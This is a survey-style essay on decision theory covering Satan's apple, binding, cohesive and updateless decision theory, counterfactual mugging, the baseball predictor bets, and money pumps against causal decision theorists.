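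First the chooser learns what A is worth, and can pay one cent to receive the value of B minus the value of A. She then forgets A's value, but not what she chose. Next she learns what B is worth, and can pay one cent to receive the value of A minus the value of B. Suppose A is worth $4. She expects to gain about 57 cents by paying the first cent, so she pays it. If B turns out to be worth $8, she expects to gain about $1.14 by paying the second cent, so she pays it. The two deals cancel out, so she is certain to lose two cents.

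If she could bind herself beforehand, she would refuse both offers. Without binding, she might plan to pay only the first time, but the second offer looks too good to refuse when it arrives. Dividing the choices between two friends who share their winnings doesn't help either. If each learns the value of one ticket, they may agree that neither will pay, but once they are back in their separate rooms, each can expect to gain by paying. They lose the two cents because they have different information, even though their interests are identical.

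### Ruin without irrationality

Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that people like Eve suffer "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind." Eve's desires never change, unlike Odysseus's, and in the authors' view she never makes a mistake.

They also reject the suggestion that each of her choices is rational but the sequence is not. They think a rule that applied only to sequences could never move anyone to act, because people make one decision at a time, and that if every decision is rational there is nothing left to criticise.

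Arntzenius and colleagues test this on a man named Fred, who must say "0" or "1" infinitely many times and wins a prize if he says "1" infinitely often. No single answer affects whether he wins, so he is always indifferent. Suppose he says "0" every time. If he could have formed an intention at the start to keep saying "1", they argue, then his mistake was failing to form it, which is a fault in one choice. Someone who accepts rules for whole sequences of choices, as the philosopher Robert Stalnaker does in a related case, could say instead that the sequence was irrational although no single answer was.

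An ordinary intention can help Fred because he never has a reason to break it, but Eve has a reason to break hers every time Satan offers another piece. On this account, then, only binding can help her. McClennen would say that she could carry out her plan without binding herself, because whether a choice is rational depends on the plan it belongs to as well as on the options still open. The claim that Eve can't be criticised if each of her choices is rational doesn't refute him, because he disputes what makes each choice rational.

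Dutch book arguments also rely on a version of the Package Principle, to infer that a whole set of bets is acceptable because each bet is. Infinitely many pieces of apple can make a bad package although each is worth taking, so Arntzenius and colleagues see no reason to trust the principle for infinitely many bets. A person may therefore be open to a sure loss from an infinite set of bets without being irrational. The paper does not challenge Dutch book arguments about finite sets.

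### Meacham's objection

Meacham identifies a general claim behind this defence, which he calls the Binding Principle. According to this principle, a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a theory of choice if it arises only for people who can't bind themselves. The 2003 paper never states the principle outright, but its authors confirmed to Meacham that they held it.

In this principle, Meacham takes binding to be an extra option in the decision tree, which leads straight to the outcome that following a plan would have produced. He does not take it to be the willpower to always do what one planned, because a person who follows causal decision theory at every choice will take every piece of the apple, however much willpower they have. A plan to refuse a piece would conflict with the theory.

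Arntzenius and colleagues wanted to protect causal decision theory, but Meacham shows that the principle also protects evidential decision theory. Arntzenius had described ten baseball games, each of which the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the chooser whether she is going to win it. An evidential chooser bets on the Red Sox either way, because she would rather win $2 than $1 and would rather lose $1 than $2. Over ten games she can expect to lose $7, while a causal chooser ignores the predictor, bets on the Yankees and can expect to gain $7.

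This looked like a good answer to "Why ain'cha rich?", because here the causal chooser ends up richer. But an evidential chooser who can bind herself will commit to the Yankees before she hears the prediction, so by the Binding Principle her losses without binding don't count against evidential decision theory. In Newcomb's problem, a causal chooser stays poor even if she can bind herself, when the predictor judged her before she was born. Anyone who uses the principle to excuse Eve must therefore give up this answer, which is one of the causal theorist's best.

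Meacham's main argument against the principle is an analogy. In a story that Gibbard and Harper used, Death has an appointment with a man in either Damascus or Aleppo, based on a reliable forecast of where he will go. Once the man decides on Damascus, he has reason to think Death will be there and that Aleppo would be safer. If he switches to Aleppo, he has the same reason to switch back, so he can never settle on a city if he follows causal decision theory.

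Some defenders of causal decision theory have answered that the man could settle on a choice if he could perform a "mixed act", such as letting a coin decide. Meacham thinks it would plainly be a bad defence to add that the instability doesn't count against the theory because it arises only for people who have no such acts. A man with a coin that Death can't predict has an even chance of surviving, whereas the man in the story has almost none. Their situations are different, so what a theory recommends to the man with the coin can't excuse what it recommends to the man in the story.

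He makes the same complaint about binding. Someone might object that causal decision theory leads Eve to disaster. Replying that it wouldn't if she could bind herself amounts to saying that she would be fine in some other situation.

A weaker principle would be reasonable, namely that it is unfair to hold Eve's ruin against a particular theory if no theory could prevent it without binding. But Eve could avoid ruin without binding by following other theories. Under those of Gauthier, McClennen and Bratman, she should stop where she planned to stop. Under cohesive decision theory, which Meacham describes, people should do what they would have bound themselves to do at the outset. So Eve's ruin does count against causal decision theory.

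It also counts against causal decision theory by the theory's own ranking of strategies. Meacham calls a decision rule self-recommending if obeying it leads a person to follow one of the strategies it would rank best if she used it to compare whole strategies in advance. Before Satan makes his first offer, causal decision theory ranks taking exactly a hundred pieces far above taking them all, but following the theory leads to taking them all.

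This is a good argument that the result counts against the standard theory, and Meacham claims no more than that. He allows that some form of the theory may still be the most plausible, since its rivals have odd results of their own. A rival must explain why any of Eve's advisers should refuse a piece. Adviser 37, for example, can't keep her in the Garden by refusing, and can only leave her with a little less apple.

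Even with binding, the plan that looks best beforehand may be a poor guide if a person's way of ranking plans is flawed. Pruss (2023), in *Binding and small probabilities*, considers someone who ignores any possibility less likely than some tiny threshold. She might approve a plan under which, if a certain unlikely event occurred, she would accept a one-in-three risk of a year's torture for a two-in-three chance of a dollar. She ignores the torture when she approves the plan because the probability that the event occurs and she is then tortured is below her threshold. But if the event occurs, she can no longer ignore the one-in-three risk, and Pruss thinks she would need real brainwashing to go through with the plan.

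### The apple as a money pump

Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014), in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, use the apple case as an objection to money-pump arguments. They argue that Eve is as open to exploitation as the professor who paid for each swap of contracts, although her preferences have no obvious defect.

Suppose that Eve is due to receive the whole apple, and so to be expelled. She would pay a small fee to have only the first piece instead, which moves her from −9 to 0.5. She would then pay a smaller fee to have the first two pieces, which are worth 0.75, and a still smaller fee for the first three. If each fee is half the value of the piece added, every trade leaves her better off. But if she makes infinitely many trades in a finite time, she ends up with the whole apple again, and has paid fees of ¼ + ⅛ + ¹⁄₁₆ and so on, which add up to a half.

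Her preferences, unlike the professor's, never form a cycle in a finite number of steps. Each trade gives her something better, and the value of what she has approaches 1 before fees. But the trades lead to the whole apple, which is worth −9. Bartha and colleagues call this drop "discontinuity at infinity".

They consider whether binding could rescue Eve, and whether she could rescue herself by thinking for longer about what she is likely to do. She would start with some probability of taking each piece, work out which choices those probabilities favour, and adjust the probabilities until they settle. In a simpler version, God expels her only if she takes every piece, and once she refuses one she gets no more. Her probabilities can settle so that she is certain to stop at, say, the hundredth piece. But she would still do better to take that piece and refuse the next. She is certain to refuse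 the hundredth only because the method never moves a probability away from zero, so the result gives her little reason to stop there.

Bartha and colleagues conclude that if neither approach works, money-pump arguments are invalid, because Eve can be exploited without being irrational. This is a serious objection to treating exploitability as proof of irrationality in every case. A defender could reply by restricting the arguments to finite series of trades, as Arntzenius and colleagues do with Dutch books. The restriction has a justification, because a finite series has a best plan and a last trade to reason back from, and Eve's series has neither. Gustafsson's arguments for the axioms of expected utility use finite series, so they could survive the restriction. But a defender would then need to explain why being exploitable in a finite series is irrational, and couldn't rely only on the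 fact that the person ends up paying for nothing.

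## Counterfactual mugging and choice by prior plan, from 2009

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a post on the online forum LessWrong, describes a case in which someone who carries out the best plan may lose money and get nothing in return. By contrast, Eve would keep the Garden and most of the apple if she stopped where she planned to, and a traveller who means to keep her promise to the driver at least gets home.

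A predictor tosses a fair coin, tells the chooser that it landed tails, and asks her for $100. If it had landed heads, the predictor would have given her $10,000, but only if it had predicted that she would pay the $100 on tails. She knows that the predictor is honest and predicts such choices reliably. She had never heard of the arrangement before the toss, and she will never meet the predictor again.

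(The idea was not entirely new. In 2007 the philosopher Kenny Easwaran had reported a story by Josh von Korff about a road in Ancient Greece on which a traveller meets either a beggar or a god each day. A reader of Nesov's post recognised it as the same problem.)

### Before and after the toss

By her prior, heads and tails are equally likely, so the two plans are worth

Pay on tails: ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950

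Refuse on tails: ½ × $0 + ½ × $0 = $0

Planning to pay is better whenever the predictor is right more than 50.5% of the time. If the predictor is right with probability r, planning to pay is worth 5,000r − 50 and planning to refuse is worth 5,000(1 − r).

Once she knows that the coin landed tails, paying costs her $100 and brings her nothing. Under CDT, she should refuse because paying can't cause any benefit. Under EDT, she should also refuse. Paying would be good evidence that she would have received $10,000 on heads, but she is certain the coin landed tails, so it is no evidence that she will receive anything.

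The proof that act-by-act choice carries out the best plan required each planned act to appear in only one term of the plan's value. Here the act planned for tails appears in both:

V(f) = ½ · u(heads, f(tails)) + ½ · u(tails, f(tails))

Planning to refuse raises the tails term by $50 and lowers the heads term by $5,000. In the problem with two transparent boxes, the chooser's plan affects how likely she is to see the million. In Nesov's case, the coin is fair whatever she plans, but her plan affects what she would get if the coin landed the other way.

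This makes paying harder to defend than drinking the toxin or rewarding the driver, where the chooser has already received her million or been rescued. Gauthier thought she should drink the toxin and pay the driver, but he would say she should refuse to pay the predictor, because committing to pay would leave her $100 worse off than not committing.

### When she would have agreed

Nesov points out that someone who knew about the arrangement in advance could sign a contract to lose $1,000 if she didn't pay the $100. On tails, she would then choose between losing $100 and losing $1,000. Both a causal and an evidential chooser might want such a contract, but not at the same times.

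LessWrong's reference page *Updateless Decision Theory* explains when causal and evidential choosers would commit to paying. A causal chooser would commit before the predictor studies her, because she could then influence the forecast. Afterwards she would refuse, even before the coin toss, because committing would bring only an even chance of losing $100. An evidential chooser would commit at any time until she learned how the coin had landed, because she would treat her commitment as evidence of the forecast.

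Either of them might also pay on the spot if she thought she could be part of the forecast. Suppose the predictor forecasts by running a simulation of her that can't tell it is a simulation. When she hears that the coin landed tails, she might think it equally likely that it did and that she is a simulation run after the coin landed heads. If she wants the original to have the money, paying is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100. This is the same $4,950 as before, but paying is now an ordinary favourable offer. The case is therefore a problem only if she is sure that the coin really landed tails.

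### Dai's updateless decision theory

Later in 2009, Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* proposed a rule under which she should pay. Dai presents it as a design for an AI's decision procedure. The procedure takes an input X, everything the chooser remembers and perceives, and returns an output Y, her action. Dai treats the world as a program that runs this procedure in one or more places. A predictor's forecast of what the procedure would return for a certain input depends on what the procedure does return for it, so Dai counts the forecast among the consequences of the choice.

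McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the exact formula. The value of returning Y on input X is

EU_X(Y) = Σ_E M(X, Y, E) · U(E)

Each E is a full account of how all the worlds she cares about might run, and U(E) is its utility. M(X, Y, E) is the probability that the worlds would run that way if the procedure returned Y on input X. She doesn't condition on having received X, so worlds in which she never receives it still count. The input only determines which of her possible choices she is now making.

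Dai works through Nesov's case for a chooser who starts with $100 and whose utility is linear in money. If she pays and the forecast is perfect, she ends up with nothing on tails and $10,100 on heads, an average of $5,050. If she refuses, she has $100 either way. Before the toss, the plan to pay is therefore worth $4,950 more than refusing.

Despite the name, an updateless chooser still uses evidence, as one of Dai's other examples shows. An urn holds five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the chooser states a probability that the ball will be red, and she scores the logarithm of the probability she gave to the actual colour. The plan with the best average score is to state the fraction of the remaining balls that are red, so she says 1/2 at first and 4/9 after one red ball. Conditionalising gives the same answers. Her score after one series of draws doesn't depend on what she would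 have said after another, so the old proof applies.

Dai corrected a flaw in the original rule in 2010. In an example from *Updateless Decision Theory*, someone shows the chooser how a coin landed and lets her ask for $10 or $20. She gets nothing if a simulation shows that she would have asked for a different amount had the coin landed the other way. The 2009 rule picks an output for the input she has received. If she is more than two-thirds confident that she would have asked for $10 on the other side, and takes that as fixed, she does best to ask for $10 now, though asking for $20 on both sides would get her more. The forgetful chooser who had to go left or right twice could also settle on a worse choice by taking her other choice as fixed.

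The corrected rule, UDT1.1, evaluates a complete plan f, which assigns an output to every possible input:

EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) · U(E)

She finds the best plan and takes the action it prescribes for the input she received. Asking for $20 on both sides is worth $20, asking for $10 on both sides is worth $10, and the other two plans are worth nothing, so she asks for $20.

### Meacham's cohesive decision theory

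In 2010 Meacham published cohesive decision theory, the rule of doing what one would have bound oneself to do at the outset. The value of a comprehensive strategy CS, which prescribes an act for every decision problem she could face, is

CoEU(CS) = Σᵢ ic(wᵢ : CS) · iu(wᵢ)

Each wᵢ is a way the world might be, and iu(wᵢ) is the utility she initially gave it. The term ic(wᵢ : CS) is her initial credence, or degree of confidence, in wᵢ on the supposition that she follows the strategy. An evidential version uses the probability of wᵢ conditional on her following the strategy, and a causal version uses the probability that following it would bring about wᵢ.

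In Nesov's case the evidential version values the paying strategy at $4,950, so she should pay. The causal version agrees only if her following the strategy can influence the forecast. If the predictor made the forecast before she was born, the causal version tells her to refuse. The date makes no difference to Dai's theory, which is concerned only with whether the forecast depends on what her decision procedure would return. (Functional decision theory later developed this idea.)

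The two theories also treat changes in taste differently. Dai's utility function is a fixed part of the procedure. Meacham's formula uses the utilities the person started with, so someone who once cared only about other people's happiness and now cares only about money would have to go on promoting happiness. Meacham therefore offers a second formula:

CoEU₂(CS) = Σᵢ cr(icᵢ) · Σⱼ icᵢ(wⱼ : CS) · u(wⱼ)

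Here u is her present utility function, and cr(icᵢ) is how confident she now is that her initial credences were icᵢ. This version is based on her present tastes, and she can apply it without remembering what she first believed.

Dai's and Meacham's theories don't require her to have made a plan. Under both, she should pay if paying belongs to the plan that ranks highest by the prior. McClennen's resolute chooser pays because she earlier resolved to, so his theory doesn't clearly apply to someone whom the predictor takes by surprise.

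### What else these theories recommend

When both boxes are transparent, the best plan, judged beforehand, is to take only the second box, whatever she sees. She should therefore leave the extra $1,000 when she can see the million, according to both updateless choice and the evidential version of cohesive decision theory.

They also tell her to leave the $1,000 when she can see that the second box is empty, because Meacham's stingy predictor would leave that box empty for anyone who planned to take both in that case. So if the predictor is right 99% of the time, one in a hundred people who follow the best plan turns down a visible $1,000 and gets nothing. Meacham counts one-boxing here among the theory's counterintuitive results.

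Another case concerns an alcoholic who likes the atmosphere at the local bar but expects that she would drink if she went. The best strategy is to go and not drink, so cohesive decision theory implies that she should go. Standard decision theory implies that she should stay at home, because it takes into account that she would probably drink.

Updateless choice also differs from Gauthier's view on threats and risky promises. In his example of the shared lane, making the sincere threat was worth more in advance than making no threat. If those are the only options, the best plan includes letting the lane fall apart in the one case in ten where the threat fails. Similarly, the farmer should keep her promise even if she is unlucky and would lose by keeping it, and with that plan she would get her neighbour's help.

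*Updateless Decision Theory* presents carrying out threats as an advantage of the theory, since people will rarely steal from someone who is sure to retaliate. Standard game theory rules out such threats by requiring each player's strategy to be best for her from every point in the game onwards. Updateless choice drops that requirement, but it then implies that Parfit's islander could be right to die for a coconut, if ignoring all threats was the best plan by her prior.

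### "The coin has already landed"

The obvious objection to paying is that the $4,950 is an average over heads and tails, and she knows the coin landed tails. Nesov rules out two other reasons to pay. He stipulates that the coin is deterministic, so no other version of her is collecting $10,000 in a parallel world. The deal is also unique, so paying can't build her a reputation.

One reader replied that anyone who wants to be the sort of person who pays has to pay when asked. Parfit objected to Gauthier that a useful disposition doesn't make the resulting act rational. That objection is stronger here, because when the coin lands tails, the disposition to pay hasn't been useful.

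Meacham discusses a more general form of the complaint, that a person should choose by her present beliefs rather than her initial ones. He answers that if "reasonable" just means maximising expected utility by one's present beliefs, the complaint assumes the theory he is questioning. He also points out that what she has learned does count, because a strategy can prescribe different acts for different states of belief.

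This is a fair reply, but it also applies to the defence of paying. Someone who defends paying because it does better on average assumes that heads should still count, which the person who refuses denies. Meacham thinks that we should judge a theory by whether its verdicts seem right across many cases. By that standard, counterfactual mugging counts against his theory more than it supports it. If utility is linear in money and the forecast is perfect, the best plan is to pay any sum below $10,000, so someone following that plan should hand over $9,999 after tails and get nothing in return.

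Some of Nesov's readers tested the verdict on cases with higher stakes, such as one in which a predictor asks her to murder 15 people. One reader answered that she should sooner believe that she had gone insane than that the offer was real. That is sensible advice, but it leaves open what she should do if she knows that she is sane and the offer is genuine.

Another reader tried to make paying seem natural with a story about a lottery. A company has sold all but two of a hundred $100 tickets, and one of the remaining two will win $10,000. The chooser is out, so her friend Bob buys one for her, and it loses. Most people would probably say that she should repay him, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. But the story differs from counterfactual mugging in ways that may explain our sense that she owes Bob $100. Bob spent his own money on her behalf, and she may want him to do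 the same again. Unless the story stipulates otherwise, she would also have received the prize even if she were not the kind of person who repays friends.

### No promise to keep

If Nesov's chooser had promised to pay, or had at least thought about such cases and resolved to pay, she might have a reason to follow through. But she has done neither, so updateless choice requires her to honour a commitment she only would have made, and it isn't obvious why a hypothetical commitment should bind anyone.

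A defender of paying can say that someone who refuses has conflicting judgements, because before the toss she would have wanted her later self to pay. In the discussion of Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), Sylvester Kollin questioned whether this amounts to dynamic inconsistency. A sophisticated chooser who knew about the arrangement would foresee her refusal and plan accordingly. Her behaviour would match her plan, which is all that Hammond's definition of consistency requires. She is inconsistent only by the stricter definition, which requires the plan she first ranked highest to still rank highest later.

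Dai replied that the agent who refuses to pay has a different defect. Before learning how the coin landed, she would have replaced her decision rule with one on which she would pay, if she could. Kollin connected this with Meacham's question of whether a rule recommends itself. The point counts against CDT and EDT as rules to adopt in advance, but it is a weaker reason to pay now, because someone who wanted to switch rules yesterday may be glad today that she didn't.

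### A predictor who rewards refusal

A reader called Caspian imagined a second predictor, "No-mega", who gives the chooser $10,000 if she would have refused to pay the first one, and nothing if she would have paid. No-mega doesn't ask her to do anything. If such a predictor is as likely to turn up as Nesov's, refusing looks like the better plan.

Suppose she will meet exactly one of them, and the probability that it is No-mega is p. Planning to pay is worth 4,950(1 − p) and planning to refuse is worth 10,000p, so paying is the better plan only if p is below about 33%.

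Some readers answered that she can ignore No-mega once she has met Nesov's predictor. A causal or evidential chooser could say this, but someone who ranks plans by the prior can't, because her answer to Nesov's predictor also determines what No-mega would have given her, just as it determines what she would have received on heads. If she still considers the heads outcome after the coin has landed tails, she must also consider the possibility of meeting No-mega.

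A better reply is that there might equally be a third predictor who rewards people for being willing to pay. If she thinks this predictor and No-mega are equally likely and equally generous, their effects cancel out, and Nesov's case again favours paying. So No-mega doesn't refute updateless choice. But what updateless choice recommends now depends on how likely she once thought she was to meet various predictors, most of whom she will never meet.

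### Whose one-half?

Even without other predictors, the argument for paying needs a prior that gives heads enough probability. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009) asks where the probability of one-half comes from. If the prior gives heads a probability of h, planning to pay has an expected value of 10,000h − 100(1 − h), which is positive only when h is above about 1%. A prior that already included the result of the toss, tails, would give heads zero probability, and the best plan would be to refuse.

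Meacham considers three candidates for a person's initial credences. The most literal is whatever she believed when she first had beliefs, but he finds it arbitrary to give an infant's beliefs such authority. He prefers the credences she ought to have if she had no evidence. These might be the same for everyone, or different people might reasonably have different ones. The third candidate is the initial credences of an ideal person in her situation.

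For a fair coin, the second and third candidates plausibly agree on one-half. They are less helpful if the predictor uses a fact of arithmetic instead of a coin. Suppose the predictor asks her for $100 because the millionth decimal digit of π is odd, and would have rewarded her if it had been even. Before doing any calculation, she might give each possibility a probability of one-half, which makes paying the better plan by $4,950. But the digit could not have been even, and the standard laws of probability give every truth of arithmetic a probability of 1. If her prior obeys those laws, the plan to pay is worth −$100.

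Nobody would think she should pay if the predictor had used the first digit of π, since everyone knows it is 3. A theory that recommends paying when the predictor uses the millionth digit therefore needs a rule for how much arithmetic the prior contains. Meacham's formula uses ordinary probabilities, so it seems to imply that she should refuse whichever digit is used. Dai's theory allows for uncertainty about arithmetic through the function M, but Dai leaves open how M should work.

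One reader of Soto's essay proposed a compromise, in which the chooser is updateless about what she observes but updates on what she calculates. She would pay when the predictor tosses a coin and refuse when the predictor uses π. This has the advantage of never discouraging her from thinking clearly. Soto doubts that there is a sharp line between observation and calculation, and notes that the philosopher W. V. Quine denied there was one. The reader answered that the chooser can count what she works out internally as calculation and what arrives through her senses as observation. That distinction seems clear enough for most purposes, but under the compromise she would give up the $4,950 that paying was worth before she worked out the digit.

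### Committing too early

Soto raises a broader worry that following a plan chosen using her prior beliefs can prevent someone from making good use of what she learns. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has worked on related theories, objected that an updateless chooser has no reason to avoid information. In his view, learning something means responding to it as her past self would have wanted.

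Soto agrees, but points out that her past self had to decide which information her later acts should depend on. Letting an act depend on what she learns about other people helps her respond well to them, but it may also let them exploit her if they can predict her response. Whether the benefit outweighs the risk depends on what the other people are like, and she has to judge this by her prior, before she has learned much about them.

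The game of chicken illustrates the problem. Two drivers speed towards each other, and each wants to keep going while the other swerves. A driver who will swerve whenever she sees that the other is committed to going straight gives the other a reason to commit. Given her prior, she may therefore expect to do better by committing to go straight whatever she sees. But if the other driver has a different prior and reaches the same conclusion, they crash. Soto, whose main concern is how very capable AI systems would deal with one another, sees no guarantee that such choosers would start with priors that let them coordinate.

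This is a serious difficulty for updateless choice as a general rule, since a person's earliest beliefs are often her least informed. It matters less in Nesov's case, where the chooser knows the predictor's rule and the odds of the coin, so waiting to learn more would not have helped her choose a better plan.

### Paying on both sides of the coin

A symmetrical version of the case removes the payer's main embarrassment, which is that she ends up poorer. Chris Leong (2026), in *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma*, restates the original form, which Leong and another LessWrong writer had discovered independently. The predictor tosses a coin and asks for $100 whichever way it lands. The predictor then pays the chooser $10,000 if the forecast is that she would have paid on the other side. With perfect forecasts, the four plans give these results:

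| Plan | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Pay on both sides | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay on heads only | −$100 | $10,000 |
| Pay on tails only | $10,000 | −$100 |
| Refuse on both sides | $0 | $0 |

After heads, what she would have done on tails is already settled, so refusing seems to save her $100. The same is true after tails. But if she refuses either way, she gets nothing however the coin lands, while if she pays either way, she always gets $9,900. This resembles the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two people does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Here the two parties are the same person after heads and after tails.

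Leong's refined version replaces the reward with a punishment. The predictor asks a person for $1, and does $1 million of damage to her if it predicts that she would have refused had the coin landed the other way. People who refuse on both sides lose $1 million however the coin lands, and people who pay on both sides lose $1.

These cases are a strong objection to entirely ignoring what would have happened if the coin had landed the other way. The person who refuses to pay can't reply that the payer does better only on average, because the payer does better in the actual situation. A causal theorist could still give Lewis's answer to the one-boxers, that the predictor is rewarding irrationality.

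But the support for paying in Nesov's original case is limited. An evidential chooser may well pay in the symmetrical version without caring about the side that didn't come up. If she expects to reason the same way after heads and after tails, paying now is evidence that she would have paid on the other side, and so evidence that she is about to receive $10,000. This makes the symmetrical version more like Newcomb's problem. In the original case, no such evidence could make paying worthwhile, because she already knows that she will get nothing.

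The link would be weaker if she were asked for $100 on heads and $200 on tails, because the two choices would be less alike. Paying on both sides would still leave her with $9,900 or $9,800, and refusing on both sides would leave her with nothing. If she no longer thinks that one choice is good evidence of the other, she should refuse according to EDT, and only a comparison of whole plans favours paying. Even then, she can accept that comparison here and reject it in the original case, as she would under Gauthier's test. Here, a commitment to pay on both sides leaves her better off than no commitment, whichever way the coin lands, whereas in the original case a commitment to pay leaves her worse off after tails.

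In the original case too, a side bet can make paying profitable whether the coin lands heads or tails. Suppose she will pay the predictor, and before the toss she bets $5,050 on tails at even odds. On heads she receives $10,000 and loses the bet, and on tails she wins the bet and pays $100, so she is $4,950 richer either way. Whatever even-odds bet a person who refuses to pay might make, someone who pays can choose one that leaves her exactly $4,950 better off than the refuser either way.

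However, after tails she has won $5,050 and could still keep another $100 by refusing, so the bet doesn't make paying the better act at that point. To place the bet, she must also know about the arrangement before the toss, when she could have bound herself to pay, but Nesov's chooser hears about the coin only after it has landed.

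## Finite sequences of offers that lose money, from 2008

Someone who refuses to pay Nesov's predictor misses a chance of $10,000 but keeps all the money she came with. The choosers who lost money for certain, such as Ivan's customer in St. Petersburg, faced endless offers or prizes with no upper limit. But from 2008, several authors described short series of small bets on which people who follow EDT or CDT lose money. In all of these cases, the chooser's utility is linear in money.

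### Betting against the Yankees

Meacham drew on a series of baseball bets from Arntzenius's *No Regrets* (2007, in print 2008) to object to the Binding Principle. In the example, the Yankees win 90% of their games against the Red Sox, and the chooser must pick one of two bets before each game.

| Bet | Yankees win | Red Sox win | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the Yankees | +$1 | −$2 | +$0.70 |
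| On the Red Sox | −$1 | +$2 | −$0.70 |

With no further information, both an evidential and a causal chooser would back the Yankees. But if an infallible predictor tells the evidential chooser before each bet whether she will win it, she backs the Red Sox either way. She can then expect to lose $7 over ten games, whereas she could expect to gain $7 if she ignored the predictor. Before each game, she would pay up to $1.40 not to hear the announcement.

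As with the two transparent boxes, her plan affects what she is likely to learn. Someone who always backs the Yankees hears good news before 90% of games, and someone who always backs the Red Sox hears it before 10%:

Always the Yankees: 0.9 × $1 + 0.1 × (−$2) = $0.70

Always the Red Sox: 0.1 × $2 + 0.9 × (−$1) = −$0.70

After either announcement, the Red Sox bet is a dollar better. But if the bettor plans to make that bet, most of the announcements will be bad news.

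The causal chooser considers which team will win, since her bet can't affect that. If she has no idea how she is about to bet, she learns nothing about the teams from hearing that she will win or lose. She stays 90% confident that the Yankees will win and bets on them, which is why Arntzenius could offer the case as an answer to "Why ain'cha rich?"

However, the answer depends on Arntzenius's assumption, made in a footnote, that she does not know which team she will back. Suppose she knows that she is about to back the Yankees and then hears that she will lose. She can infer that the Red Sox will win, so she wants to switch. But if she expects to back the Red Sox, the same announcement means that the Yankees will win, so she wants to switch back.

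An evidentialist can also use the two-boxer's defence, since among people who hear the same announcement, those who back the Red Sox always finish a dollar ahead. Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, object that the example is subtly incoherent, in a way that undermines its force against EDT. One oddity is that the predictor can be infallible only if nobody follows a plan of backing the Yankees if she hears that she will win and the Red Sox if she hears that she will lose. When the Red Sox are going to win, neither announcement to someone with that plan can be true.

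Even so, the bets test EDT more directly than Newcomb's problem does. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein 2024) points out that cohesive and functional decision theory agree with EDT about Newcomb's problem, so an argument against one-boxing isn't specific to EDT. In the baseball case, cohesive decision theory would favour always backing the Yankees, at least if we exclude plans that could make the predictor's task impossible.

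Arntzenius thinks EDT goes wrong by allowing a person to foresee that new information will reverse her preferences. She should take the advice of a friend who shares her tastes and starting beliefs but has learned more, and her better-informed future self is like such a friend. The resulting requirement, which Arntzenius calls Weak Desire Reflection, is that the value she now gives an act should equal the average value she expects to give it after learning more.

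EDT violates this requirement because it uses probabilities conditional on acts. If she updates properly, her present probability that the Yankees will win equals the average of her possible later probabilities. This needn't hold for her probability of winning the bet given that she backs the Yankees. That probability is 0.9 before the announcement, and afterwards it is 1 if she hears good news and 0 if she hears bad news. If she expects to back the Red Sox, she expects bad news nine times in ten, so the average of the later values is only 0.1. CDT satisfies the requirement as long as its states are detailed enough to fix each act's outcome, or the chances of its outcomes.

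But Arntzenius isn't satisfied with CDT either. Someone who follows it may regret a decision as soon as she has made it, merely because she now knows what she decided.

### A box that is probably empty

In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) show how a seller could profit from that kind of regret. The seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted which box, if any, the buyer would take, and put $3 in each box she was expected to leave. Both know that these predictions are right 75% of the time.

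| Prediction | Box 1 | Box 2 |
|---|---|---|
| She buys box 1 | Empty | $3 |
| She buys box 2 | $3 | Empty |
| She buys neither | $3 | $3 |

Let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be her probabilities for the three predictions. Box 1 holds money with probability p₀ + p₂, and box 2 with probability p₀ + p₁. Since p₀, p₁ and p₂ add up to 1, these two probabilities add up to 1 + p₀. At least one of them must therefore be a half or more. Her choice can't change yesterday's prediction, so by CDT the more promising box is worth at least

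½ × $3 − $1 = $0.50

Refusing is worth nothing, so buying a box is a favourable offer. But the box she buys holds money only if the prediction was wrong, which happens a quarter of the time. On average, buyers therefore gain

¼ × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

An evidential chooser makes this second calculation before deciding, and buys neither box. The causal buyer accepts the calculation once she has paid, because she then knows which box she took.

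Two-boxers in Newcomb's problem could say that they never had a chance at the million, but the buyer was free to keep her dollar, so she doesn't have that excuse for losing money. A causal theorist can still point out that someone who walks away was probably always going to, and that the seller probably foresaw it. Both boxes then held $3, and she could have made $2 by buying one. That is true, but it is little comfort to someone who loses all her money by following CDT in a series of such sales.

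To profit from a causal buyer, the seller needs to predict her choices only slightly better than chance. With 51% accuracy, $2.02 in a box would be enough to tempt her, and the seller would still make about a cent per sale. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that most people follow exploitable patterns in rock-paper-scissors. By October 2020, one online program had reportedly played 2.2 million rounds and won 61% more often than it lost. If the buyer were a deterministic computer program, a seller who had its code could predict it perfectly.

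If the buyer chose a box by tossing a coin that the seller couldn't predict, she would make at least 50 cents on average. But CDT never requires her to toss it, because the coin's value is the average of the two boxes' values and so can't be higher than both. The seller could also empty both boxes on seeing a coin. A causal buyer would then avoid the coin and buy a box as before.

Arntzenius proposes that a chooser should deliberate until her beliefs about her own act settle, an idea that comes largely from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. Suppose box 1 looks better at first. She becomes a little more confident that she will buy it, but doesn't decide yet. This makes it more likely that the seller foresaw her choice and left box 1 empty, so box 2 begins to look better and she becomes more confident that she will buy box 2 instead. She stops when she thinks she is equally likely to buy either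 box, because neither then looks better.

This removes the foreseeable regret but not the loss. Each box still seems worth at least 50 cents more than it costs, so she is still certain she will buy one. If the seller can predict which, she loses 25 cents on average. On the view Arntzenius tentatively prefers, the theory assesses only the beliefs she ends up with and doesn't prescribe an act, which he admits is odd.

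Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest a different solution, in which the buyer considers several sets of probabilities and judges each act by the set that is worst for it. If box 1 is probably empty under one set and box 2 is probably empty under another, she buys neither. She can still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because doing so gets her $1,000 more under every set. This would save her money, but she would no longer be maximising expected utility with a single set of probabilities.

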